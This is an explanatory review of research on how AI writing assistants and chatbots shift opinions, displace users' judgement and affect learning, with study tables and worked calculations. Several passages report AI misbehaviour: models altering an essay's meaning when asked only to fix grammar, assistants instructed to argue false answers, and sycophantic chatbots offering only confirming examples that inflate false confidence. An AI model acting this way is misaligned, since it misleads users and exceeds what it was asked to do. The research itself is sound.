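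Abdulhai and colleagues had models edit the 2021 student essays about self-driving cars. The researchers chose the instructions, so self-selection can't explain the results. All three models moved the essays in a similar direction, generally towards support for the cars, and changed their meaning even when told to correct only the grammar. One student had argued that America was perhaps not ready, since "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". A Claude Haiku model asked for a grammar edit dropped the "perhaps" and wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". The new sentence still concluded that America is not ready, but its reason now supported the opposite conclusion.

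The models had also received an expert's comments on each essay, some about content, which gave them some reason to change more than the grammar. This probably explains only part of the problem, because the emotional tone changed even more without the comments. The models were also small, cheap ones from 2025, and newer models may follow such instructions better.

### Are ordinary assistants slanted too?

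Jakesch, Bhat, Williams-Ceci and their colleagues all used assistants they had deliberately slanted. Jakesch and colleagues say they chose a strong slant to explore what such a tool could do. These studies show that a company or government could shift opinions through a writing tool, but not that Gmail or ChatGPT is doing so. To answer this serious objection, researchers have to show that ordinary assistants lean consistently and that the lean affects the people who use them.

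There is good evidence that language models favor particular positions when they write about contested issues. *IssueBench* (2025) tested models on writing requests that didn't ask for a particular stance, and every model had a consistent default stance on at least 70% of the issues, though a default can be neutral. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) ran a similar test on 107 issues from the Swedish election. GPT's answers were mostly neutral on 77 of them, while Grok mostly supported the proposal on 50 and DeepSeek on 38. The proposals came from both the left and the right, so these figures measure a tendency to argue for whatever the prompt mentions rather than a party preference.

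In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to improve real social media posts while preserving the writer's voice and meaning. They scored each post's stance from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) before and after the edits. Gemma 3 12B, for example, moved posts towards favouring every topic tested except atheism, which it moved them against. The other models mostly shifted posts in the same directions.

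Even a slight bias in AI edits could add up if people form opinions partly from each other's posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues describe an edit that turns an opinion x into mx + (1 − m)ν, where m is the share of the writer's view that survives and ν is the opinion that the AI leaves unchanged. Suppose that everyone starts at 0.5, m is 0.9 and ν is 1, so that the first edit moves a post from 0.50 to 0.55. If each person's opinion is always 20% their original view and 80% the average of the edited posts they read, opinions settle at x = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (0.9x + 0.1), which gives x ≈ 0.64. People's opinions have then shifted by 0.14, compared with the 0.05 that the first edit added to each post. This example assumes a network in which AI edits every post, whereas real people also talk, read the news and ignore each other.

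### Do ordinary assistants change minds?

*Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) comes closest to testing an ordinary writing assistant. Students read about a person and wrote an essay recommending a career. The recommended job matched the stereotype for the person's gender in 71% of essays written with a deliberately biased model, 45% of those written without AI, and 39% of those written with an ordinary, neutral model. The neutral model therefore didn't make recommendations more stereotyped overall. It may still have slanted them toward typically male jobs, since students who used it recommended those jobs to both men and women about 60% of the time.

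Most of the other evidence comes from conversations. The best evidence for the objection is *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), in which American voters discussed a policy with a model. A model told to argue for one side moved opinions by over 10 percentage points more than a model given no such instruction. When the model had no such instruction, the researchers detected no shift towards its own measured position, and could rule out even the smallest effect they had decided in advance to count as meaningful.

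A chatbot can change people's opinions without moving them towards its own. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans talked with one of six ordinary models about a policy topic or, in the control group, about travel. Average opinions in the policy group moved in directions similar to those in earlier deliberative polls, where citizens read balanced material and question experts, while opinions in the travel group did not. The models therefore influenced opinions, but may have done so largely by providing useful information. An ordinary model can also move people towards one side of an issue. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), people who talked aloud with a model about feminism moved towards the view that feminism has not gone far enough, even when the model had no instruction to persuade them.

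The objection therefore holds for the size of the effect but not for its existence. Half a point on a five-point scale is a reasonable estimate of the effect of an assistant set up to argue one side, but a poor one for an ordinary assistant, which sometimes has no detectable effect. Conversations also differ from inline suggestions because people in a conversation know they are discussing the subject. The direct test would be to give writers an ordinary inline assistant on topics where it has a known lean, and measure their opinions weeks before and after.

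### How long the shifts last

The 2023 experiment measured opinions within minutes of the writing task, and Dolan notes that Williams-Ceci and colleagues also measured only short-term effects. These results don't show whether participants still held their new opinions a week later.

Studies of persuasive conversations give a rough idea of how long the effects of writing suggestions might last. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI moved attitudes by 12.9 percentage points immediately after the conversation. After 5 to 10 months, 1.9 points remained, about a seventh of the original effect, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect of writing suggestions should fade at least as fast if they work mainly by bringing one side's arguments to mind. It might last longer if people persuade themselves by writing, especially when they have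 written a post that friends have read and that they have had to defend.

The political risk depends heavily on how long the shift in opinion lasts. Naaman told Science News that changing 20,000 minds in Pennsylvania would be enough to flip an election. A shift that disappears within days could do this only if people wrote about the election shortly before they voted. But participants used these assistants only once. Someone who writes with the same tool every day may receive new suggestions with the same slant before the effect of earlier ones wears off.

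## How ready answers replace a person's own judgement

People can reasonably disagree about standardized tests, so someone whose view of them shifts after using a writing assistant hasn't necessarily made a mistake. When a question has a correct answer, researchers can check whether AI improved or worsened a person's judgement, and experiments have found both. People often accept a chatbot's answer whether it is right or wrong, and they tend to feel more confident either way.

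### What changes when the answer comes first

Suppose the parent who is writing to a school about a phone ban wants to know whether a study shows that bans improve exam results. Without help, they would have to read the study, might notice that the schools with bans also had smaller classes, and might conclude that they can't tell whether the bans helped. This is tiring, but getting stuck is one of the main ways people find out that they don't know something. If a chatbot answers first, the parent has less reason to read the study and can't easily tell from a smooth, confident paragraph where the difficulty was.

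Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked 200 people to plan events such as a camping trip and a dinner party. Participants could look at a plan by GPT-4, and did so for 81% of the events. More than half of the plans they then submitted were over 80% similar to the AI's. The researchers had secretly deleted an important step from each AI plan. That step appeared in 30% of the plans by people who had declined the advice, but in only 15% of the plans by people who had taken it. Those who took the advice seem to have rarely asked what the AI's plan lacked. The advice was still useful, since people who took it covered 55% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 27% for the others.

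People who declined the advice may already have been more careful planners, so in a second experiment, with 300 people, Colombatto and colleagues randomly chose who would see it. Seeing the advice raised people's confidence in both the AI and themselves.

### Fast, slow and artificial thinking

Psychologists often distinguish fast, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. Daniel Kahneman's 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* made the names System 1 and System 2 famous. Suppose a notebook and a pen cost £11 together, and the notebook costs £10 more than the pen. System 1 suggests that the pen costs £1, but then the notebook would cost £11 and the pair £12. System 2 can work out that the pen costs 50p, if something makes the person doubt their first answer. The distinction describes this kind of mistake well, though critics think that two systems are too few or too neat.

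*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) proposes adding a System 3, AI reasoning outside the brain, to the fast and slow systems of human thinking. It distinguishes two ways of using System 3. In cognitive offloading, a person uses an aid to reduce mental work but keeps thinking about the problem, for example by asking a chatbot for a calculation and checking that the result makes sense. In cognitive surrender, the person adopts the AI's answer with little scrutiny, so that it replaces their own judgement. Shaw and Nave think surrender can be rational, since the AI's answer may be better than the person's own.

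Wharton Executive Education (2026), part of the business school where both researchers work, reports their view that System 3 is "as influential in today's decision making as intuition and deliberation". Their experiments don't measure anything that broad. It is also unclear why AI should count as a system of human thinking. A student who copies a friend's answer also skips intuition and deliberation, yet psychologists have never needed to count the friend as a separate system. The idea of cognitive surrender is still useful, even if System 3 is only a new name for advice.

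### What people did with right and wrong answers

Shaw and Nave ran three preregistered experiments with 1,372 participants in total. Each participant answered seven puzzles like the one about the notebook and pen. A comparison group had no AI, and everyone else could use a GPT-4o chatbot on most or all of the puzzles. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. Which answer it gave was random, with each about equally likely. Participants were free to ignore the chatbot.

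| Correct answers | Without AI | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Experiment 2, no time limit | 46.9% | 80.0% | 20.4% |
| Experiment 2, 30 seconds per puzzle | 32.6% | 71.3% | 12.1% |
| Experiment 3, no reward | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Experiment 3, reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The AI columns for experiment 2 cover only people who consulted the chatbot at least twice, which makes the gap between them look larger than in the other experiments. The pattern is otherwise the same across the experiments. Time pressure lowered accuracy, and a reward of 20 cents per correct answer with immediate feedback raised it, but people always did much better when the AI was right.

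In experiment 1, people who had the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for people without it, even though half of its answers were wrong. Their confidence didn't fall significantly when the chatbot happened to give them more wrong answers.

Participants consulted the chatbot on roughly half of the puzzles in experiment 1. When they did, they followed 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones. The 80% figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence because its wrong answer was the one that comes to mind first, so many people would have given it anyway. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure because it compares randomly assigned groups, but it is an average over all the puzzles, including those where people never opened the chat. If having the chatbot available made no difference on those puzzles, its wrong answers cut accuracy by about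 27 points where people did consult it, and its correct answers raised accuracy by about 46.

The same problem affects Shaw and Nave's estimate of how common surrender is. When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed its answer 73% of the time, and Shaw and Nave count every such case as surrender. But that 73% would also include people who thought hard about the puzzle and fell for the tempting answer. To separate them from people who surrendered, researchers would need to observe people's reasoning, or use wrong answers that hardly anyone gives unaided.

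People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its mistakes, while those who enjoyed effortful thinking or scored well on a short reasoning test were less affected. People rejected 20% of the AI's wrong answers without rewards and feedback, and 42% with them. Shaw and Nave introduced the two together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

### How reliable does the AI have to be?

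Someone who copies every answer from an AI will be right as often as the AI is. If they would get 46% right alone, copying improves their accuracy when the AI is right more than 46% of the time.

Shaw and Nave's participants didn't copy everything, and they rejected wrong answers more often than correct ones, so a worse AI could still help them. If r is the share of the AI's answers that are right, the results of experiment 1 give

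accuracy with AI = 71.0r + 31.5(1 − r)

This equals the 45.8% that people achieved alone when r is 14.3/39.5, or about 0.36. An AI that is right more than 36% of the time would therefore have improved the average score. The chatbot in the experiment was right half the time, which puts accuracy with AI at about 51%, slightly better than with no chatbot.

If people treated a 90% reliable AI in the same way, they would get 67% right, compared with 90% if they copied every answer, so they would be deferring to it too little. But the break-even point rises when people do better alone. With rewards and feedback, it was about 53%, and the chatbot that was wrong half the time no longer helped.

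Outside an experiment, a single figure for reliability can mislead. A chatbot might correctly answer 95% of general questions about school policy but only 60% of questions about a particular school, which a parent would get right 85% of the time. The parent should follow the chatbot on general questions but not on questions about the school. To do this, they need some idea of how reliable both they and the chatbot are on the question being asked. Whether someone who defers for good reasons is still thinking independently is a separate issue.

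### Fewer people say "I don't know"

A person who is unlikely to be right can also suspend judgement by declining to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 people, that tested how AI affects this choice. Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, so the model, Step 3.5 Flash, got almost every question wrong. Participants could always write "I don't know" or leave the answer blank.

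| Share of questions people declined to answer | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1a | 36% | 6% |
| Experiment 1b | 44% | 3% |
| Experiment 2, no money at stake | 17% | 1% |
| Experiment 2, money at stake | 21% | 2% |
| Experiment 3, no money at stake | 32% | 2% |
| Experiment 3, money at stake | 41% | 8% |
| Experiment 4, no money at stake | 35% | 1% |
| Experiment 4, money at stake | 39% | 7% |

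In experiment 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically, much like a summary above search results. The effect was about the same as in the other experiments, where people had to request the answer.

When money was at stake, people won 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so answering made sense financially only if their chance of being right was above 50%. In experiment 3, people without AI lost about half a cent per question on average, while people with AI lost about six cents. Money made people more careful. They requested advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and with AI available their accuracy rose from 11% to 16%. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that money would make people decline more often, but that this effect would be smaller when they had AI. They found no such difference in any of the three experiments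 that tested it.

In experiment 2, the only one that measured confidence, average confidence when no money was at stake was 30 out of 100 among people without AI and 76 among people with it. Marcoccia and colleagues compare this with earlier research in which searching the internet led people to overrate how well they could explain things. A chatbot may have a stronger effect, because it usually gives one answer, while a search can turn up pages that disagree.

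Marcoccia and colleagues argue that, because the advice was nearly always wrong, following it can't have been sensible delegation. This argument is only partly convincing, because the participants didn't know the advice was bad. Several leading models got most of these questions right when the researchers tried them, so a person who trusts chatbots on film trivia may have good reason to, based on experience. People also normally stop saying "I don't know" after they look something up.

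The fall in correct answers is harder to excuse. When no money was at stake, people without AI got 27.5% of the questions right and people with AI got 9.2%, so some people must have accepted a wrong answer from the AI when they would otherwise have answered correctly. We can't tell from these experiments what would happen with an AI that is usually right. People might still decline to answer less often, but that could be an improvement.

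### Assistants that are always wrong

If people trust a chatbot because it has usually been right, a run of mistakes should make them stop. Jones, Wong and colleagues tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), using two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. Participants first answered 30 questions alone, then discussed five of them with an assistant for up to five minutes each. The researchers had secretly told the assistant which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false claims. For each participant, it argued for the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

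| Share who adopted the assistant's answer in the fifth conversation | Always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure people, with feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure people, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Confident people, with feedback | 67% | – | 21% |
| Confident people, no feedback | 38% | – | 48% |

Feedback meant seeing the correct answer after each conversation. People who got it learned to trust the unreliable assistant less, though not by as much as its four straight mistakes justified. People who got no feedback didn't learn this at all. The difference between 38% and 48% in the last row could easily be chance, so a record of mistakes probably doesn't make an assistant more persuasive, but it didn't make the assistant less persuasive either.

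For the confident people, the fifth question was the one they had answered correctly and been surest about, with an average confidence of 95%. The assistant always argued for the wrong answer to this question. Nearly half of those who had met only the always-wrong assistant and received no feedback still changed their answer. They had worked out their own answer beforehand, so forming a view before asking AI isn't enough protection by itself.

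Knowing the subject does help people judge an AI's answers. Across the four experiments, people who were 90% confident in their own answer were about 17 percentage points more likely to accept a correct answer from the AI than a wrong one. For people who were 50% confident, the difference was about one point. People often ask chatbots about things they know little about, and for many of these questions, such as those about careers, they get clear feedback late or never.

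These figures show how persuasive an assistant can be when told to argue for a falsehood, which is unlike most everyday use. The label "AI" doesn't fully explain them. Among confident people, 42% switched after a conversation, compared with only 17% when the assistant just displayed "The correct answer is" followed by its choice. In another experiment, people ended up choosing the advisor's answer in 83% of conversations with GPT-5 and 65% of conversations with another participant. The human advisors were ordinary people who often didn't know the answer, so a physics teacher might have done much better.

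### How agreement raises confidence

A sycophantic chatbot can also mislead people without saying anything false, by offering only examples that fit what they already think. Batista and Griffiths (2026) show in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that this would mislead even a perfectly logical person.

They use a task that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960, in which people try to discover the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. Suppose a user considers two rules equally likely. Rule A is "even numbers that go up by two", and rule B, the real one, is "any even numbers". Suppose also that one in ten sequences chosen at random under rule B happens to go up by two. The user suggests rule A, and the chatbot offers 8-10-12 as another example. Every sequence under rule A would look like this, but only a tenth of those under rule B would. Bayes' rule, the standard formula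 for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, therefore gives

belief in A = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.91

A second example of the same kind raises the user's confidence in rule A to 0.99. Both examples are genuine and the user's arithmetic is correct, but the user wrongly assumes that the chatbot chose the examples without regard to their guess. If it had chosen at random from sequences that fit the real rule, the first example would have had a 90% chance of ruling out rule A.

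Batista and Griffiths prove that, averaged over many such users, the chatbot's examples don't change belief. The proof assumes that users suggest each rule as often as they believe it, so here half suggest A and half B. Those who suggest A move to a 0.91 belief in A. Those who suggest B get an example that fits B, which rules out A nine times in ten and otherwise raises their belief in A to 0.91. The average belief in A is then 0.5 × 0.91 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.91, or about 0.5, which is where it started. Individual users have become much surer, even though their average belief is no closer to the truth.

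To test this, the researchers had 557 people play three rounds of the game with GPT-5.1. The real rule was that all three numbers had to be even. In each round, participants stated their best guess at the rule and rated how likely it was to be correct, from 0 to 100.

| Sequences the chatbot offered | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ones that fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
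| Its own choice, with no special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| Ones that contradicted the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The confidence results strongly support the argument. The ordinary chatbot made people slightly more confident, although nearly all of them were wrong. Random examples made people doubt their guesses and helped far more of them find the rule.

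The evidence on discovery is less clear. People who saw contradicting examples didn't find the rule significantly more often than people who saw confirming ones. Among people who used another version of the chatbot, which praised their thinking, 11.8% found the rule, a higher rate than with the ordinary chatbot. Batista and Griffiths call the discovery rates for the ordinary and confirming chatbots statistically equivalent, but their test allowed a difference of almost 12 percentage points, which is very lenient when both rates are below 10%. The experiment also had no group without a chatbot, so it doesn't show that people would have done better alone.

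Praise may still matter in a real conversation. Jones and colleagues found that people were more likely to adopt the assistant's answer if its first message flattered them. But the researchers didn't assign flattery at random, so something else about those conversations may explain the difference.

### Making people or chatbots pause

One remedy is a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think before they can continue. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two such steps on 214 people doing writing tasks, such as summarizing product reviews. The AI produced a plan and a draft. Before judging the draft, some participants had to identify assumptions behind the plan, such as the idea that the longest reviews matter most. Others had to say how the result would change if the AI altered a key step. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

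The question about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding to people's mental workload. Asking both questions worked no better and may have worked worse. Participants thought the "what if" question was more helpful, however, so a company that chose between the two by asking its users would probably pick the less effective one. The advantage of looking for assumptions makes sense if the main danger is failing to notice what an answer leaves out. The assumptions question might not help with film trivia, where a one-word answer contains few assumptions.

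Developers can also try to make the chatbot less agreeable. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, instructed a version of GPT-5.4-mini to put accuracy ahead of agreement. When a simulated user kept pushing it towards wrong answers, it was right 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the ordinary version. But people who used it to discuss policy or improve their emails found it less respectful and less satisfying, and trusted it less. It didn't significantly affect how often they changed their opinions or how good their final emails were. It made people more likely to leave a policy discussion less confident than they had entered it, which is some evidence that it reduced false certainty, though some of the confidence they lost may have been justified.

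A third possibility is a chatbot that sometimes says it doesn't know. None of these experiments tested one, but Shaw and Nave's figures indicate the possible benefit. If their chatbot had declined to answer whenever it would have been wrong, and people had then done as well as they did alone, average accuracy would have been about 58% instead of 51%.

A real model can't identify exactly which of its answers are wrong, so it would also withhold some correct ones. In experiment 1, a correct answer raised accuracy by 25 points and a wrong one lowered it by 14. Abstaining would therefore have improved accuracy only when the chatbot's answer had less than about a 36% chance of being right. The threshold should be higher where a wrong answer does more harm than no answer, as with a drug dose. Abstaining could also do harm if it led people to trust the remaining answers too much. Researchers could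 test this by repeating the film experiment with an assistant that sometimes says "I don't know". They could check whether people become more willing to say it too, including on questions where the assistant gives a confident wrong answer.

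## Whether regular use weakens unaided thinking

Someone who accepts a chatbot's wrong answer may still be able to work out the right one alone later. Tests taken without the chatbot give good evidence that students often learn less when AI does their practice for them, although some experiments find that AI helps people learn. There is very little evidence that people permanently lose skills they already had.

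### Effort, learning and ability

Suppose a student has ChatGPT solve her algebra homework. She does less mental work, which is cognitive offloading. If she then fails an exam question she could have answered had she done the homework herself, she has also learned less, but she hasn't lost an ability, because she never had it. Her teacher would lose one if he let ChatGPT solve every equation for a year and could then no longer solve them himself.

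A student who never learned a skill and a teacher who lost it could get the same low score on a test without AI. Only an earlier test can show which of them once had the skill. *AI as Teammate*, a 2026 paper on medical training, uses "de-skilling" only for the decline, through long disuse, of a skill the person once had. Offloading a task to AI may do no harm by itself, since few people need more practice at tasks such as formatting a bibliography.

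### What practice does for the learner

Homework helps students partly because trying to recall a method strengthens their memory of it, usually more than rereading it for the same time. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, cite experiments by Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke in which practice tests also helped students organize new material. Attempting a problem also exposes mistakes. A student who gets x = 4 when the answer is 6 can look for the step where she went wrong, but if she copies the 6, she may never learn that she misunderstood anything.

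Jane Rosenzweig of Harvard's writing centre, quoted in USC Annenberg's *AI as ‘Tool for thought’*, says that "we figure out what we think through writing". Someone who has to explain in their own words why a study supports a phone ban may notice while writing that it doesn't. Someone given a finished paragraph would have to read it critically to notice the same problem.

A skill could fade simply because a person stops using it. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, suggest a further cause. Once people are used to getting answers in seconds, working alone may feel slower and harder than before, so they turn to AI sooner and practise even less. They also get fewer chances to find out what they can do. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), a study of students, calls this kind of spiral a "cognitive debt cycle", but presents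 it as a possibility rather than a finding.

### Brain activity and reported effort

The best-known study of AI and thinking, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), is the source of the phrase "cognitive debt". Its 54 participants wrote essays with a language model, with a search engine or without any tools, in groups of 18 that kept to the same condition for three sessions. The researchers recorded brain activity through electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG) and estimated how closely the signals from different electrodes were connected. Connectivity was strongest in people who wrote without tools and weakest in those who used the model. The people who used the model also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting them.

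"Your Brain on ChatGPT" reports that people who used a language model to write essays "consistently underperformed" over four months. But they wrote only three essays with the model in that time, so the study provides little evidence about regular use. Their difficulty quoting from their essays is also unsurprising, since people struggle to quote sentences they didn't write.

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in a critical comment on the study, calculate that it needed about 159 participants. The original team may have run up to 1,000 statistical tests on the EEG data, and didn't explain clearly how it corrected for chance findings. The team also counted connections that were stronger in one group than in another, which doesn't measure overall brain activity. Weaker connectivity could reflect a different strategy or lower motivation. People who used a search engine could quote their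 essays about as well as people without tools, which counts against the idea that any outside aid builds up a cognitive debt. The study is reasonable evidence that people do less of the work of writing when a model writes for them, but weak evidence of lasting effects.

The main evidence about effort at work is a survey of knowledge workers, people who mostly handle information in their jobs, which Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues presented at a 2025 conference on human-computer interaction. According to Singh and Guan, workers who had more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking. Confidence may make people careless, or people may feel confident when they give AI easy tasks, which need little thought anyway. The survey can't show whether anyone had become worse at thinking. Even people's reports of their own learning can mislead. Research cited by Strömberg and colleagues found that students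 often take the struggle of active learning as a sign that they are learning badly.

### Practising with AI and then working alone

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran one of the first large experiments to test students after taking the AI away. Of about 1,000 high-school students in Turkey, some had unrestricted access to GPT-4 while practising mathematics. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that these students did 48% better than the control group in practice, but 17% worse in a later exam without AI. Another group used a version of GPT-4 that gave teacher-written hints instead of solutions. This largely removed the harm, according to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), so AI use alone doesn't explain the lower scores. But this is only a modest success if students would have learned about as much without AI.

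Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in adults recruited online. Participants solved fraction problems or answered reading questions, and a randomly chosen group could ask GPT-5 for help. After about ten minutes, that group lost access to GPT-5 without warning, and all participants were given three more problems to do alone. They could skip any problem without penalty.

| Final problems, without AI | Solved, never had AI | Solved, had AI before | Skipped, never had AI | Skipped, had AI before |
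|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, experiment 1 | 74% | 57% | 11% | 20% |
| Fractions, experiment 2 | 77% | 71% | 7% | 10% |
| Reading | 89% | 76% | 1% | 8% |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could pass this test by copying its answers. This removed 43 people from the control group and only six from the AI group, which left more people with weak arithmetic in the AI group. The second experiment screened people before they had access to AI, and the gap shrank from 17 points to six. The difference in skipping in the second experiment could easily be due to chance.

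A few minutes with a chatbot is unlikely to have erased anyone's knowledge of fractions. The control group had just practised on a dozen problems, while many people in the AI group had not, and some in the AI group may have been annoyed to lose the chatbot's help. Giving up probably explains part of the gap. In the reading experiment, the AI group's solve rate was 13 points lower and its skip rate was seven points higher. If people could have answered the extra questions they skipped, skipping accounts for about half the difference. Pay didn't depend on correct answers, so participants had little reason to persist.

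In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked the assistant for answers solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% of those who had asked for hints. This fits the results from Turkey, but people chose how to use the assistant. Those who said they hadn't used it at all solved 89%, compared with 77% in the control group. Having access to an assistant they didn't use is unlikely to have made them better at fractions, so they were probably more able or more motivated to begin with. The same may be true of those who asked for hints.

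Programmers may also learn less when AI helps them. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin randomly assigned some software engineers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with an AI assistant, and those engineers later showed less mastery of it than those who learned without one. The study had only 52 participants, according to *Brainrot* (2026), so the size of the effect is uncertain.

### Thirty months of homework

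School students use AI for years, and nobody has randomly assigned them to do so. Strömberg and colleagues instead followed 26,811 students aged roughly 12 to 18 in one Chinese county for up to 30 months, as AI use rose from almost nothing to about 80%. They used a difference-in-differences method, which estimates the effect of starting to use AI as

(users' score after − users' score before) − (non-users' score after − non-users' score before)

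Six months after students started using AI, their homework scores had risen by 18% and their time per assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to 45, but their scores in monthly exams without AI had fallen by 20%. Before they started, their scores had closely tracked those of students who never used AI. The drop in exam scores was larger among heavier users, at 30% for those who reported five or more hours of use a week and 5% for those who reported less than one.

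About four-fifths of the established users finished homework faster than even the fastest non-users, which suggests that AI was doing it for them. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users scored about as well as them on exams. The strongest students lost more than the weakest, perhaps because they had been getting more out of their homework.

The direction of this effect is convincing, but its size is surprising. In mathematics, scores fell by 0.84 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of a typical class to about the bottom fifth. The loss in Turkey was 0.19 standard deviations, enough to move the same student only to about the 42nd percentile. Yet the time students in China saved on homework was only 5–6% of their weekly study time. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that students also used AI for other schoolwork, which seems plausible. Students also self-reported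 when they started using AI, and some may have started because they were already losing interest in school. The researchers reply that scores almost never fell this far among students who didn't use AI.

AI users scored about 7% lower on average on the entrance exams to high school and university. The larger losses of 24% and 18% apply to students who had used AI for at least two years, a small group because few students used it before 2024. These exams cover several years of material, so the growing loss probably reflects lessons that students never properly learned rather than knowledge they lost by using AI.

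*Faster Completion, Less Learning* supports the same conclusion without relying on students' memories of when they started. It uses data from a commercial learning platform to compare mathematics problems that a chatbot can easily solve with ones it can't. After ChatGPT's release, study time on the easily solved problems fell sharply, and students later did worse on supervised questions that tested what they had retained. The data cover 3.2 million interactions over ten years, according to *PAUSE* (2026).

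### Experiments in which AI helped

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found a more encouraging result. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Some were allowed to use ordinary ChatGPT, and the rest were allowed no AI. On a test taken immediately afterwards without AI, the ChatGPT group got 63% of the questions right, compared with 56% for the other group. More rule-breaking in the ChatGPT group may explain up to a third of that gap. A week later, the ChatGPT group was still about five percentage points ahead, and the essays they wrote on their own were slightly clearer and more relevant.

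AI helped here but not in Turkey, probably because it took over a task that the test didn't directly measure. Students with ChatGPT spent less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching, and the test was about the topic. In Turkey, AI solved the same kind of problem that students later faced in the exam. Everyone in the American experiment also had the same limited time in a supervised room, so students with AI had little reason to finish early. At home, they might have taken the AI's essay and stopped working. The better essays a week later suggest that people can learn without drafting every sentence themselves.

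Contractor and Reyes also compared students by how they used ChatGPT. On a test a week later, those who used it mainly for explanations scored 0.29 standard deviations above students without AI, and those who had it do the writing scored 0.19 above. The difference between the two ChatGPT groups is small, and it may have other causes because the students chose how to use the tool.

Other experiments have also found gains or no clear change. Contractor and Reyes combined their results with those of 13 earlier randomized experiments and found that AI improved learning by 0.18 standard deviations on average, though many of those experiments used specially designed tutors or teacher guidance. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), people who had used an AI assistant did no worse after losing it, and those with less education did slightly better than similar people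 who had never had it. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) found no reliable benefit or harm in later rounds without AI. People who had used AI still rated their success in those rounds more highly, so they may not judge their own learning well.

An experiment by André Barcaui suggests the opposite, though its students also used ChatGPT to learn about a topic. Business undergraduates in Brazil who had studied with unrestricted ChatGPT scored about 11 percentage points lower on a test of what they remembered roughly six weeks later, according to a blog post by maroffo (2026). The post rightly objects to people who call this loss permanent, since a single test after six weeks can't show that.

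Two widely reported papers should not count as evidence for either side for now. Springer Nature retracted one, which claimed large benefits of ChatGPT for learning, because of discrepancies in its analysis, Futurism reports. News outlets linked the other, a study of 1,923 adults, to cognitive harm. It was under investigation in June after critics said some of its results looked mathematically impossible, according to Retraction Watch's *Journal investigating paper on cognitive impact of generative AI* (2026). The study's author disputes several of the criticisms and says it never claimed to show cognitive decline.

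### Thinking first or asking first

If practice is useful because it makes people recall what they know, they should learn more by trying a problem before asking AI than by reading its answer first. Complete beginners might be an exception, because they have little to recall and may need to see a solution before they can attempt a problem.

People who give this advice often cite a fourth session in the study by Kosmyna and colleagues, in which 18 participants switched conditions. Those who had written without tools and then used the model showed better recall and more activity in several brain areas. Those who had started with the model and then wrote alone showed weaker connectivity in some frequency bands. But only the first group had AI in that session, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the order from the effect of the tool in use. Everyone also wrote on a topic they had already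 written about. Stanković and colleagues point out that the paper contradicts itself on which group quoted its essays more accurately.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) is more useful, although it doesn't compare the two orders directly. Participants solved logic puzzles with a simulated assistant, and asked for help more often when requests cost them less. Those who asked for help did worse once the assistant was gone. Their performance depended more on how much they had reasoned for themselves while they had the assistant than on how often they had asked for help. This suggests that an early attempt helps only if the person makes a real effort.

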